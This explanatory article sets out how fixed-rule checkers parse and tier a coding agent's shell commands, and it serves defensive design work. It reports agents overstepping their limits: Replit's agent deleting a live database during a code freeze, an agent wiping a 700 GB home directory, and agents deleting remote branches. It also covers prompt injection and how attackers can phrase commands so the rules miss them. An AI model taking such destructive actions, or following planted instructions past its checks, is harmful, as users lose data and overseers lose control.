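# Fixed rules that sort a coding agent's shell commands into run, disposable-copy and forbidden tiers

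## What does a command checker do between a coding agent and the terminal?

A command checker is a program that examines each command a coding agent proposes and returns a verdict before the command runs. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing them and proposing commands to complete a programming task. The commands go to the shell, which reads a line of text such as `git status`, starts the program it names and shows the output in a terminal. Developers use the shell to install packages, run tests and publish code, but one short command can also erase a disk.

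A checker built on fixed rules judges each command by written conditions that always give the same verdict for the same command in the same context. Some other checkers use a second language model instead. In the scheme described here, the rules sort commands into three tiers. Commands in the run tier execute directly on the real files. Commands in the copy tier also execute, but the system can discard their file changes afterwards. Commands in the forbidden tier never reach the shell.

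### The path of one command

A language model produces only text, so it "can only propose shell commands", as OpenAI puts it. An ordinary program around the model, the harness, executes them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. One is a shell tool, which takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool.

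In Bolin's example, the model requests the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of a file. The harness runs the command, adds the printed text to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message instead of a tool request. One user instruction can set off hundreds of tool requests, too many for anyone to read comfortably.

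When the agent requests a command such as `cat README.md`, the harness passes the command's text and the working directory to the checker. The checker compares them with its rules and returns a tier, and the harness doesn't start the shell until it has that tier. *CARE* (2026), which presents a checker for Linux shell commands, requires the checker to return a verdict on each command before the shell has any side effect, to be fast enough to run on every command, and to leave a trace that explains each decision.

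When the checker refuses a command, the harness returns the reason to the model in place of the command's output, and the model can propose something else on its next turn. In the automatic approval mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the refusal also includes an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the model and turns to the user, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Without a limit like this, an agent could keep proposing variants of a refused command until one got through.

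### Where the checker can sit

The simplest place for a command checker is inside the harness. Claude Code, for example, evaluates its permission rules in its own process before a tool runs, according to *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a University of Vermont guide for staff and students.

A harness can also call a hook, a script that the user supplies and the harness runs at a fixed point. In Anthropic's example, the script receives the full command, finds a dangerous deletion in it and prints a decision to deny it. Claude Code then blocks the command and shows the model the reason. If the script prints nothing, the command must still pass the ordinary permission rules.

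The checker can also sit lower down, in a wrapper around the shell. OpenAI has released an experimental package of this kind, and Socket's *@openai/codex-shell-tool-mcp* reproduces its description. The package contains a modified version of Bash, the most common Linux shell. Before starting any new process, this Bash queries a server to check whether the process may run.

The checker's input depends on its position. In the harness or a hook, it receives the line as the model wrote it and must work out which programs the line will start. In the wrapper, the shell has already worked that out, and the checker receives each program as it is about to start. But if a line chains three commands and only the last is forbidden, the first two may have finished before the wrapper checks the third, whereas a checker in the harness or a hook can read the whole line in advance and refuse all of it.

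A command checker covers only shell commands, wherever it is placed. Claude Code also has built-in tools that read and edit files without starting a shell, and the University of Vermont warns that restricting file access through either the shell or these tools does not automatically restrict it through the other. Similarly, Bolin notes that Codex's operating-system limits apply to its own shell tool, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

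A checker will eventually crash or meet a command it cannot parse. It fails closed if it then refuses the command or assigns it to the stricter tier. According to Anthropic's documentation of permission rules, Claude Code asks the user for approval when it cannot fully parse a command, instead of treating the command as harmless. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters, because its analysis does not parse them. The *Hooks Reference* for Command Code, another coding tool, describes the opposite behaviour. If a hook script ends with an unexpected error code, the tool it was checking runs anyway, so a bug in the script would disable the protection it was meant to provide.

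### Why there is a middle tier

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a prototype with these three tiers and gives examples of each. `git status` belongs in the run tier because it lists which files in a project have changed without altering their contents. `pip install` belongs in the disposable-copy tier because it downloads a Python package and writes it into the user's programming environment, which is usually what the user wants but sometimes breaks a working setup. `mkfs` belongs in the forbidden tier because it creates a new filesystem on a disk, which can make everything already there inaccessible, and a coding task almost never needs it.

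A checker that can only allow or block commands has no good verdict for `pip install`, or for commands that build a program, reformat its source code or generate files. Such commands are a large part of programming. If the checker blocks every command that changes something, the agent can look at the project but cannot work on it. If it allows them, some bad changes will reach the real files. When a third tier runs these commands on a disposable copy, the checker only has to recognise that a command changes files in a way the system can undo, without predicting which changes will be bad.

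Many products instead ask a person to approve commands. OpenAI's own rules for Codex, for example, let common harmless commands run without approval, and either block specific dangerous commands or send them to a person. But people approve almost everything. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. An experiment in the same article is better evidence that people approve dangerous commands, since a high approval rate could simply mean that nearly all the commands were fine. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

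These numbers call for caution because the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result while announcing a product that replaces manual approval. A developer guarding a real project might do better. Still, users' settings suggest that many find the prompts tiresome. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule to let shell commands through. Many of these rules cover a whole interpreter such as Python, which can do practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

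### Copy, sandbox and approval

A disposable copy, a sandbox and a request for approval are safeguards with quite different purposes, but they are easy to confuse, partly because products often combine them.

A disposable copy keeps a command's changes away from the real files until the system decides whether to apply them. A snapshot, which is a saved state of the files, gives similar protection by letting the system restore the earlier state after the command has changed the real files.

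A sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on the files and networks a process can reach, and it does not undo changes made within those limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex's default sandbox blocks network access and limits writing to the active workspace, the folder of the current project. Codex can edit files and run commands in that folder automatically, so the sandbox would not stop a command that deletes all the source code there.

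*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes a sandbox that confined each task's writes to one directory and had no network connection. A fixed filter also rejected recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything inside it, and fork bombs, which are programs that copy themselves until the machine stalls. Without the filter, these commands would still have been destructive inside that directory.

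An approval prompt only determines who decides whether a command runs. Once the user clicks "yes", the command can do anything the sandbox allows, and the user can't undo its changes without a copy or snapshot. Checkers whose middle verdict is a warning have the same limit. *CARE*, for instance, sorts commands into allow, warn and deny, but a warning doesn't protect files by itself.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, combine all of these safeguards in a system called Caper. Caper runs the agent's commands in a container, a closed environment with its own files and, in this case, no outside network. Before each command, it takes a snapshot of the container. It then runs the command, records what happened and sends a report to a language model, which decides whether the effects fit the user's task. If the model allows the command, the container keeps its new state; otherwise,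 Caper removes the container and starts a new one from the snapshot.

Here the decision comes after the command has run, so the snapshot is needed to undo any damage. The network limit is just as necessary, because a command with network access could send a password to a stranger before the model had read the report, and restoring the files would not undo that.

### Rules and instructions

A rule acts on a command after the model has proposed it, whatever the model's reasons for proposing it. Anthropic writes in its documentation that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Many users try to protect their files by telling the agent to leave them alone, either in the prompt or in the project file that holds standing guidance for the agent. These instructions make some commands less likely, but the model can still propose them, and the instructions don't change which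 commands the harness allows.

Harnesses describe their limits in the prompt. Bolin notes that Codex adds a message about its sandbox and when to ask for permission. This is sensible because a model given the limits will try fewer commands that cannot succeed. But the operating system enforces the sandbox whether or not the model follows the message.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), whose account draws on Lemkin's social media posts, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", a declared ban on changes. However the freeze was implemented, it did not stop the agent's command from reaching the database.

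### Honest mistakes and planted instructions

An agent can do damage while trying to help. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that in August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost his home directory, about 700 GB of files, to an agent that was testing a safeguard against accidental deletion. Guillemot had asked for a script to clean up temporary files. The agent tested whether the script would recognise the home directory as a dangerous target, and it did. But the test's cleanup step used the same variable name as the test, so it deleted the home directory. Guillemot recovered most of the data from other records. If the test had run in a disposable copy that covered his home directory, the deletion would have affected only the copy.

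Anthropic distinguishes mistakes, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect, from overeager behaviour, where it understands the goal but does more than the user would approve. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted to alter a production database. Mistakes and overeager behaviour are much the same problem for a command checker, because nobody is trying to get past the rules.

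In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows it instead of the user's request. How often this works depends heavily on the model. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, compared with an average of 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models with their permission checks off. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that comparison, and the attacks included web browser tasks as well as ordinary tool use.

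Planted instructions and the agent's own mistakes also tend to produce different kinds of harm. Wu and colleagues test their system on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which a coding agent receives a legitimate request that can go wrong. Planted instructions account for 275 of the tasks and the agent's own mistakes for 174, while the rest are explicit requests that turn out to be dangerous in the particular project. The first two groups have similar numbers of tasks involving destruction of the file system, 30 and 32. Harmful outbound network traffic appears in 37 of the tasks with planted instructions but in only 4 of those with mistakes. The benchmark's designers chose which tasks to write, so these counts don't measure how often each danger occurs in practice. The pattern is still plausible, because attackers often want to steal something, whereas an agent's mistakes mostly cause damage.

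The disposable-copy tier works well against an agent's mistakes, because these mostly damage files that the system can restore. It cannot recall data that has left the machine, so protection against instructions planted by an attacker depends more on the forbidden tier and the sandbox's network limits. The forbidden tier is also weaker against attackers than against mistakes, because an attacker can write a command in a form that the rules don't cover. Anthropic warns that a rule denying a command covers the form its model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

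## How does the checker read a shell command before it runs?

Before it can apply a rule, the checker has to work out which programs a line will start. There are often several, because the shell lets users join commands with operators such as `&&`. *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) splits 158,610 shell calls by Claude and 264,670 by Codex into the programs they start. Of Claude's calls, 84.2% contained more than one program, and the average was 5.62 programs per call. For Codex the figures were 28.7% and 1.53. At those averages, a checker that read only the first program on each line would miss more than four fifths of the programs Claude starts and about a third of those Codex starts. Many of these are ordinary tools for searching and displaying files, but the checker has to find them before it can identify them as such.

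### Text, word list and syntax tree

A checker can work with a command in three forms: raw text, a list of words or a syntax tree. This harmless compound command, a line that contains several commands, shows the difference:

`grep "red; blue" colours.txt | wc -l && git status`

Here `grep` finds the lines of a file that contain the text `red; blue`, and `wc -l` counts them before `git status` runs.

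A rule can search the line's raw text for a word such as `grep`, which is fast and requires no knowledge of the shell. But the role of a word or character depends on its surroundings. The search would also find `grep` in a line that only prints a sentence about `grep`. Similarly, the shell treats a semicolon as the end of a command, except inside quotation marks, where it is ordinary text. A checker that cut this line at every semicolon would get a fragment beginning with `blue"`, which isn't a command.

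The operating system does not receive a line of text when it starts a program. It receives a list of words, in which the first names the program and the others are its arguments. The shell turns the example into three lists:

```
["grep", "red; blue", "colours.txt"]
["wc", "-l"]
["git", "status"]
```

The quotation marks are gone and `red; blue` is now a single argument, so the semicolon isn't mistaken for a command separator. Word lists suit prefix rules, which match when a command's first words equal a given list. A prefix rule for `["git", "status"]` matches only the last list. However, the lists omit the operators, so they don't show that `wc` receives the output of `grep`.

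A syntax tree keeps both the words and the operators. A parser builds it from the text by following the shell's grammar, without running anything:

```
&&
├── |
│   ├── grep "red; blue" colours.txt
│   └── wc -l
└── git status
```

The tree shows that `grep` feeds `wc`, and that `git status` runs only if `wc` succeeds. In a longer line it would also show which words name a file to write to and which commands are nested inside others. These connections can matter more than the individual programs. *CARE*, for example, rates the structure of a command from 0 to 1. An ordinary pipe like the one above gets 0.05, while a pipe into a program that executes the text it receives gets 1.

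### How Codex splits a script

According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex compares a command's list of arguments with the list in each prefix rule. This works directly when the command is a single program. When the model writes a line for the shell, though, the command's list has the form `["bash", "-lc", "..."]`, where the last item is the whole script. A prefix rule for a program inside the script would never match, because the first item is always `bash`. Codex therefore treats this form and its equivalents for `zsh` and `sh` as special cases.

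The checker first parses the script with tree-sitter, a library that builds syntax trees. It then checks that the script is a linear chain of plain words and the operators `&&`, `||`, `;` and `|`. The operator `&&` runs the next command only if the previous one succeeded, `||` runs it only if the previous one failed, and `;` runs it in either case. Quoted text counts as a plain word if it contains nothing for the shell to fill in.

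If the script passes, Codex breaks it into separate word lists, applies the rules to each and keeps the strictest result. The `grep` example passes and becomes the three lists shown above. In an example from OpenAI, the user has allowed `git add`, and the model joins it to a command that deletes the entire filesystem. Codex evaluates the deletion separately, so the permission for `git add` does not apply to it.

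A script fails the check if it contains any of the following:

- a redirection, which sends output to a file or takes input from one
- a substitution, which inserts the output of one command into another
- a variable
- a wildcard such as `*`
- control flow such as `if` or `for`

Codex then leaves the script whole and applies the rules to the single list that begins with `bash`. This happens even with `ls *.py`, which lists the Python files in a folder, so a rule that allows `ls` doesn't approve it.

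OpenAI describes this behaviour as conservative, and it is for rules that allow commands, because a rule allowing a harmless program cannot accidentally approve a complicated script that contains it. But rules that restrict programs don't apply inside the unsplit script either, so its safety depends on the sandbox and on how Codex treats commands that match no rule. Users also have to avoid the shortcut of allowing everything that begins with `bash -lc`, since that would approve every unsplit script.

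How often Codex leaves a script whole depends on what the model writes. In February 2026 the developer Dylan Hurd wrote in a Codex change note that `gpt-5.3-codex` "really likes to write complicated shell scripts". When the model requests permission to run a command, it can suggest a prefix rule, but some of the suggested rules would not have approved that command. Hurd's change hides those suggestions from the user.

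### How Claude Code splits a line

Claude Code can read many commands that Codex does not. According to Anthropic, it recognises the four separators that Codex accepts, plus `|&` (which also passes on error messages), `&` (which runs a command in the background) and line breaks. It runs a compound command without a prompt only if every part either matches an allow rule or belongs to a built-in set of read-only commands. All the parts of the `grep` example are read-only, so Claude Code runs it without asking.

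A rule that denies a command or requires a prompt applies if any part of the line matches, including a command inside a substitution or the body of a `for` loop. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that requires a prompt before `git clean`, which deletes files that Git isn't tracking. The prompt still appears when `git clean` is inside a substitution and the outer command only prints its output. Permission to run a line, by contrast, has to cover everything in it.

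Splitting the command also determines what a user's approval covers later. If a user approves `git status && npm test` and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule for `npm test` alone, because `git status` never needed approval. The rule applies to `npm test` whatever precedes it on the line.

This method can approve an unsafe line, because parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, `cd`, which changes the current folder, and `git status` are both read-only, but Git can run scripts stored in the folder where it starts. Claude Code therefore prompts the user when a line combines a `cd` into a different folder with a Git command, even though it would run either one alone.

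### Wrappers and redirections

Some programs exist mainly to run other programs. `timeout 30 npm test` runs a project's tests and stops them after 30 seconds, but its first word is `timeout`, so a simple prefix rule for `npm test` would not match. Before matching its rules, Claude Code removes wrappers such as `timeout`, `time`, `nice`, `nohup` and `stdbuf`. It also removes `xargs`, which turns its input into arguments for another command, but only when `xargs` has no options of its own. Users cannot change the set of wrappers it removes.

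A command can also begin by setting a variable, as in `NODE_ENV=test npm test`, and the variable can change what the program does. When Claude Code checks a command against an allow rule, it ignores the variable only if it is on a list of known-safe ones. For deny and ask rules, it ignores any variable set this way, so the rule still applies to the program that follows.

A fixed list inevitably leaves out many programs that can start others. Claude Code's list omits tools that run a command inside a development environment or a container, such as `npx` and `docker exec`. A broad rule that allows one of these tools therefore allows any command it starts, so Anthropic advises users to name both the tool and the inner command in the rule. For some other wrappers, including `watch`, which repeats a command at intervals, Claude Code prompts the user even if a broad rule allows them.

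*runok 0.1.1*, a small open-source checker, removes the wrappers `sudo` (which runs a command with administrator rights), `bash -c` and `xargs`, then applies its rules to the command inside. It does this recursively, so it can handle nested wrappers if it recognises each one.

Redirections raise a different problem because the shell opens the file, not the program. `ls > files.txt` runs only `ls`, which lists a folder's contents, but the shell also creates or overwrites `files.txt`. Claude Code checks the file after `>` as if the model had asked to edit it with a built-in tool, and the file after `<` as if the model had asked to read it. A user who allows `git commit` therefore hasn't allowed the agent to write that command's output to any file it chooses.

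Claude Code requires approval if the output file's name contains a wildcard or starts with `~`, the shorthand for a home directory. It does not check output sent to `/dev/null`, which discards it. Anthropic added the check on input files in version 2.1.257 and did not add one for `tee`, a program that copies its input into a file, until version 2.1.269. Developers evidently extend this kind of checker case by case, as they notice more ways for a command to touch a file.

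### Rewriting commands into a standard form

Removing wrappers is one kind of normalisation, which rewrites different spellings of a command into a standard form so that one rule can cover them all. In PowerShell, the Windows shell, `gci`, `ls` and `dir` are all short names for `Get-ChildItem`, and Claude Code applies a rule for the full name to the short ones too.

*CARE* normalises each command in a separate stage before parsing it. A fixed sequence of rewrites removes wrappers such as the `sh -c` in `sh -c "git status"`, standardises quotation marks and escape characters, decodes some encoded text and undoes simple disguises. The stage makes a single pass and starts no other program. The same input always produces the same output, and normalising that output again changes nothing. Later stages receive both the original and the rewritten words, so a rule can match either.

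The paper calls this normalisation bounded because it does not try to recover everything a command could mean. The limits keep the checker fast, but they leave in place any disguise that the fixed set of rewrites doesn't cover. Because this stage never executes the command, it cannot cause the damage it is supposed to prevent.

*CARE* then builds a syntax tree with bashlex, a Bash parser written in Python. The tree contributed little in the paper's main test. With the structural layer switched off, *CARE* stopped 161 of 220 dangerous commands instead of 167, and it still stopped 1.82% of harmless commands. Without the layer that classifies what each program does, it stopped only 93 dangerous commands. But the test commands came mostly from public collections of attack examples and everyday commands. Correct parsing may matter more for lines like Claude's, which contain five or six programs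 on average.

### Why the checker cannot work out the final command

Even a perfect parser may not give the checker the complete command, because the shell fills in some parts only when it processes the command to run it. The Architecture of Open Source Applications describes how Bash transforms its input in a series of stages before executing a command. Several of these stages are expansions, in which the shell replaces part of the text with a value. For `ls $FOLDER`, it inserts the variable's current value. For `wc -l *.txt`, it inserts the names of the text files in the folder at that moment. For `echo $(date)`, it runs `date` and inserts the output.

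A checker could look up some of these values in advance, but an earlier command on the same line might change the variable or create another text file. The checker would generally have to run the inner command to get the value of a substitution, but it is meant to judge that command first. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues point out in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* that expansion can even determine which commands a script runs.

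A 2015 bug in the updater for Steam, a video game platform, illustrates the danger. The updater stored the path of its installation folder in a variable and later ran a line that deleted everything in that folder. If a user started the script in a particular way, the variable was empty, and the same line deleted every file the user had permission to change. The text of the line was identical in both cases, and the variable was set more than 340 lines earlier.

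The SaSh system analyses scripts more deeply than a command checker does. It simulates a script using symbols in place of unknown values, records the conditions that lead to each possible path, and uses a solver to determine whether a dangerous outcome can occur. In a collection of 61 faulty scripts, SaSh found 115 of 116 documented bugs, while ShellCheck, a widely used tool that looks for suspicious patterns in the syntax, found 42. The researchers derived SaSh's bug categories from a review of their test scripts, so its score probably overstates how well it would do on other scripts. But SaSh also found 70 previously unknown bugs in open-source projects, and the gap between the two tools suggests that checking syntax alone misses many bugs.

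SaSh still relies on approximations because the researchers consider it infeasible to list every possible result of expansion. It tracks rough limits on each value and assumes that a command succeeds unless the script explicitly handles its failure. SaSh found 97 of the bugs within a second and the other 18 within a minute, whereas *CARE* without its language model takes an average of 0.34 milliseconds per command. A wait of up to a minute would be impractical before each of an agent's hundreds of commands, but might be acceptable before an occasional long script.

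### What happens to unclear commands

Some commands can never be fully resolved, so each checker needs a default for them. Codex treats the whole script as one invocation. Claude Code asks the user, and it can treat even a small defect as a parsing failure. For example, it does not split a line that ends in `&&` with nothing after it, so an allow rule for the command before the `&&` does not approve the line.

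A checker can sometimes allow a command without knowing every value in it. Claude Code runs `ls *.py` without asking because every option of `ls` is read-only, so the command is harmless whatever file names the shell inserts. It asks when an unquoted wildcard follows `find` or `sort`, because a file name can look like an option and some of these programs' options write or delete files. Treating programs differently spares the user prompts that Codex's broader treatment of wildcards might cause, but Anthropic has to keep track of what each program's options do.

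GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification*, a draft from July 2026, describes a simpler method for the permission system of the Copilot software development kit. The parser reads through the text without building a syntax tree, keeps track of quotation marks and substitutions, and splits the text at operators and line breaks outside them. In each piece, it skips any leading variable settings and shell keywords such as `then`, and takes the next word as the program's name.

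If the parser finds several names, the rules must allow all of them. If it finds none, the permission system denies the command unless a rule contains the full command word for word. According to the specification, the parser is "not a shell sandbox", and a recognised name does not prove that a command is safe.

*CARE* refuses a command it cannot parse only if the text also contains a high-risk word. In a test with 65 dangerous Bash commands, bashlex failed to parse 11%. The paper presents these failures as automatic refusals, but its figures leave some doubt. *CARE* stopped 89% of the Bash commands, so if it refused all the unparsed ones, about as many that it did parse must have got through. Yet it stopped 100% after the researchers adapted the commands for `zsh`, where none failed to parse.

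A checker with a copy tier can also send unclear commands to the disposable copy instead of prompting the user or refusing them. Many scripts with loops and redirections change only project files, but a script that the checker cannot fully read may do more, so the copy's coverage and the sandbox's network limits are especially important for these commands.

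## How do fixed rules assign a command to a tier?

Once the checker has split a line into separate commands, it compares each command with a list of rules. A rule pairs a condition with the tier for commands that meet it. A very small rule set could look like this:

```
git status       run
pip install *    copy
mkfs *           forbidden
anything else    copy
```

Here `*` stands for any text, so the rule for `pip install` covers every package. The last line is the fallback, which sets the tier for commands that no other rule matches. Most of the products discussed below require a person's approval where this rule set uses a disposable copy, but this doesn't affect how their rules match commands or settle conflicts between rules.

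### What a rule can match

The narrowest condition is an exact command. In Claude Code, a rule without a `*` matches only the command as written, so a rule that allows `npm test` does not cover `npm test --silent`, which runs the same tests with less output. Exact rules usually fail this way, because agents vary their options. Commands that contain a `*` are also a problem, because Claude Code reads a `*` in a rule as a wildcard instead of an ordinary character. Anthropic gives the example of a command that deletes every file ending in `.tmp`. Even if the user writes it out as a rule, Claude Code continues to ask for approval each time.

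A prefix rule matches more commands because it specifies only the first words. In an example from OpenAI, the prefix `["gh", "pr", "view"]` matches commands that display a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project on GitHub. The rule can list alternatives at one position, so `["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]]` also matches commands that list pull requests. But neither rule matches `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, which also displays a pull request, because the `--repo` option comes before `view`. A prefix can also be too short, as with `["gh"]`, which would match every `gh` command, including those that merge changes or delete a project.

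A wildcard rule can leave any part of the command open. In Claude Code, `ls *` requires a space after `ls`, while `ls*` also matches `lsof`, a different program that lists open files. A prefix rule can have the same problem if it compares characters instead of words. IBM's *Approval settings* for its coding agent Bob describes an approved command as a prefix of the full command string, so approving `ls` may also approve `lsof`.

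The position of the wildcard matters even more. `git log *` allows only commands that show a project's history, but `git * main` allows any Git operation if the command ends in `main`. Claude Code warns users at startup about rules like the second. Wildcards also work differently from tool to tool. When the shell fills in file names, `*` stops at a slash, so users may expect the same of a rule. But the wildcard in CodeBuddy, another coding tool, is designed to match slashes, according to its *Permission Rules* documentation, because otherwise `ls *` would not cover `ls /tmp/x`.

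Regular expressions are a more powerful kind of text pattern, with notation for alternatives, repetition and ranges of characters. Suppose a user wants to stop `chmod 777`, which lets everyone on the machine change a file, and writes this pattern:

`chmod 0?7[0-7][0-7]`

The regular expression matches `chmod`, an optional zero, a 7 and two more digits. It also matches `chmod 755`, a normal setting for folders, and `chmod 700`, which keeps other users out. False matches like these are common with regular expressions because harmless commands can contain text that looks dangerous. *CARE* tests for them with 170 harmless commands of this kind, including one that sets folder permissions to 0755.

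A rule can also match the location a command acts on. JetBrains's coding agent, Junie, lets users approve edits by the start of a file's path, but it applies these rules only to paths "canonically inside" the project. A canonical path is a file's real location after the system has followed any links. Without this check, a rule could treat a file elsewhere as part of the project because a link inside the project points to it.

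Location rules can also be too strict if they ignore whether a command reads or writes. `cat /etc/os-release` harmlessly prints the Linux version from a file in a system folder, but a ban on everything in `/etc` would block it. *CARE* therefore rates the risk of reading from system folders at 0.10 and of writing to them at 0.70. For secret keys, both ratings are 0.85, since a command that reads a key may already be leaking it.

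A permission that matches too many commands, or a ban that matches too few, can let a dangerous command run. The opposite errors only waste some of the user's time, which is a good reason to write narrow permissions and broad bans. Claude Code enforces this distinction in one part of its rule language, where deny and ask rules can match a single input to a tool but allow rules cannot. Anthropic explains that one acceptable input does not make the whole request safe.

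### When several rules match

Suppose a user forbids `aws *`, which covers every command of Amazon's cloud tool, and separately allows `aws s3 ls`, which lists stored files. Both rules match `aws s3 ls`, so the checker needs a way to choose between them. There are four common schemes:

| Scheme | Ban written first | Permission written first |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest match wins | Forbidden | Forbidden |
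| First match wins | Forbidden | Run |
| Last match wins | Run | Forbidden |
| Most specific match wins | Run | Run |

Codex and Claude Code both let the strictest match win. Codex collects all the matching rules and applies the most restrictive decision. Claude Code checks every deny rule, then every ask rule, then every allow rule, and stops at the first match, which has the same effect. For a checker with three tiers, the scheme is:

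```
tier(command) = strictest tier among all matching rules
run < copy < forbidden
```

The order of the rules doesn't affect which tier is strictest, so a team can combine its rules with those of a project and an individual developer without worrying about which file loads first. Changes are also fairly predictable, because a new ban can only make a command's tier stricter and a new permission only affects commands that previously matched no rule.

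The drawback is that a narrow permission cannot make an exception to a broad ban. To let the agent use `aws s3 ls`, the user has to remove the ban on `aws *` and then either ban the harmful `aws` commands one by one or leave them to the fallback.

Letting the most specific rule win makes exceptions easy, but requires a way to measure how specific a rule is. For prefix rules, the checker can count words. It is harder to say which of `git * main` and `git push *` is more specific when both match `git push origin main`. The answer is even less obvious when one rule concerns a program and the other a folder.

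Under first-match and last-match schemes, the user controls exceptions through the order of the rules. OpenCode's *Permissions*, the documentation of an open-source coding agent, describes a last-match scheme. Its example starts with a rule to ask before every shell command, followed by rules that allow `git status` and `git diff` and deny `git push`. If the user moved the general rule to the end, it would override the others, and the agent could get approval for a push that the user meant to forbid.

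Combining rule files is also riskier when order matters. OpenCode puts each agent's rules after the global rules, so an agent's permission can override a global ban. For bans that must hold everywhere, OpenCode provides separate policies, which it applies after the ordinary rules and any saved approvals. A policy can turn "allow" or "ask" into "deny" but can never grant access, so policies in effect add a strictest-match layer on top of OpenCode's last-match scheme.

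OpenCode also uses the strictest result when one operation involves several objects, such as a change to several files. It first finds the last matching rule for each object, then denies the operation if any of the results is a denial. A tool can use one method to choose between rules for a single object and another to combine the results for several objects.

Docker's agent software checks rules in a less intuitive order: deny, then allow, then ask. An ask rule therefore has no effect on a command that an allow rule covers, and Docker advises users to narrow or remove the allow rule in such cases. In a three-tier checker with this order, a rule that sends `git clean` to the disposable copy would have no effect if another rule allowed all `git` commands, and the command would delete real files.

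An order of precedence can also cover permission controls other than rules. In Anthropic's software development kit for agents, a hook runs before the rules, but its approval does not override a deny or ask rule. Anthropic says deny rules also apply in the mode that otherwise bypasses permission checks.

### When no rule matches

Even a long rule set covers only a small fraction of the commands an agent could propose, because developers install new programs and many projects define their own scripts. The fallback determines what happens to every command that no rule matches, so it usually affects more commands than any single rule.

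The fallback for unmatched commands also determines what the user has to list. If unmatched commands run, the rules must name every dangerous command, and any the user forgets can reach the real files. If unmatched commands are forbidden, the rules must name every program the agent needs, and each omission interrupts its work. The same fifty rules could therefore be permissive or very restrictive, depending on the fallback.

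By default, OpenCode runs a shell command that no specific rule covers. According to its documentation, OpenCode asks for approval when no rule matches, but some rule always does, because every agent starts with a base policy whose first rule allows every action on every resource. Users who want to be asked about such commands have to add a broad ask rule, as in OpenCode's own example.

Other tools have an explicit setting for commands that match no rule. Junie's rule file has a `defaultBehavior` field, which JetBrains sets to "ask" in its example. According to *Tool Permissions*, part of the documentation for the code editor Zed, each tool can have its own default, and a global default applies to the rest. Zed's deny and confirmation rules still apply when the global default is "allow". Claude Code's equivalent setting is `defaultMode`, which lecture slides from UT Austin explain as "what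 happens with no matching rule".

A copy tier provides a better fallback for commands that match no rule, because the system can run them in a disposable copy. If the command is harmless, this takes some extra time and disk space. If it damages files in the copy, the system can discard the damage. This works only for changes the copy covers, so the sandbox still has to restrict network access. With this fallback, the user doesn't have to anticipate every harmful or useful command.

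### Jing's gate: judging places instead of names

Most of the rules described so far start from a program's name. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, describes a checker that mainly judges where a command acts. The paper calls this checker a gate. It does not read the text of a command itself. A separate component, the realiser, first turns the text into a structured description that includes:

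- the verb, meaning the operation, such as `cp` for copying a file
- the operands, or the things the operation applies to
- the real location of each target and the zone it belongs to
- any variables set in front of the command
- a digital fingerprint of the program file, if the command gives its path

The study's test system has five zones. The first is a working area where the agent can write and only the gate limits what it does. The second holds files that the operating system would let the agent write to but the gate treats as protected, which let Jing separate the gate's effect from the operating system's. The third belongs to the administrator, the fourth is a writable area outside the workspace, and the fifth is everything else, which counts as foreign.

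For `cp notes.txt backup/`, the realiser would identify the verb `cp`, its two operands and the zone of each. If `backup` is an ordinary folder in the project, both operands are in the working area. If it is a link to a folder elsewhere, the destination is in another zone, even though the command's text is the same.

The gate then applies seven rules. The zone rule checks the resolved targets, and another rule protects the top folder of the workspace. Without it, a command to delete the whole project would look acceptable, since the project is in a writable zone. Other rules cover sensitive verbs, the identity of the program, commands that expand to several targets, and whether the targets match those the agent declared. The last rule fails closed when the realiser cannot describe the command or the gate has an error.

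The gate returns ALLOW, ASK or DENY. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) defines these verdicts for an earlier Windows version. ALLOW permits the command automatically, and DENY refuses it unless someone explicitly overrides the refusal. ASK requires a person's approval, and the system refuses the command if nobody answers within a fixed time. When a line contains several commands in sequence, the Linux gate checks each one separately. If it denies any of them, it denies the whole line. A line with more than one distinct target goes to review.

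A single rule about a folder can protect it from many programs without the user having to list each one, provided that the realiser correctly identifies the target. Rules about places and effects are also easier to move between operating systems. Jing reviewed 82 entries from the Windows rules whose Linux equivalent was in doubt and found a new Linux form for 43.

A Windows rule can protect a system folder by referring to a variable that holds the folder's path. Translating the variable's name literally for Linux can break the rule, because Linux distinguishes between capital and lowercase letters in variable names and Windows does not. The translated rule can then refer to a different variable or an empty one, and so protect the wrong folder or nothing.

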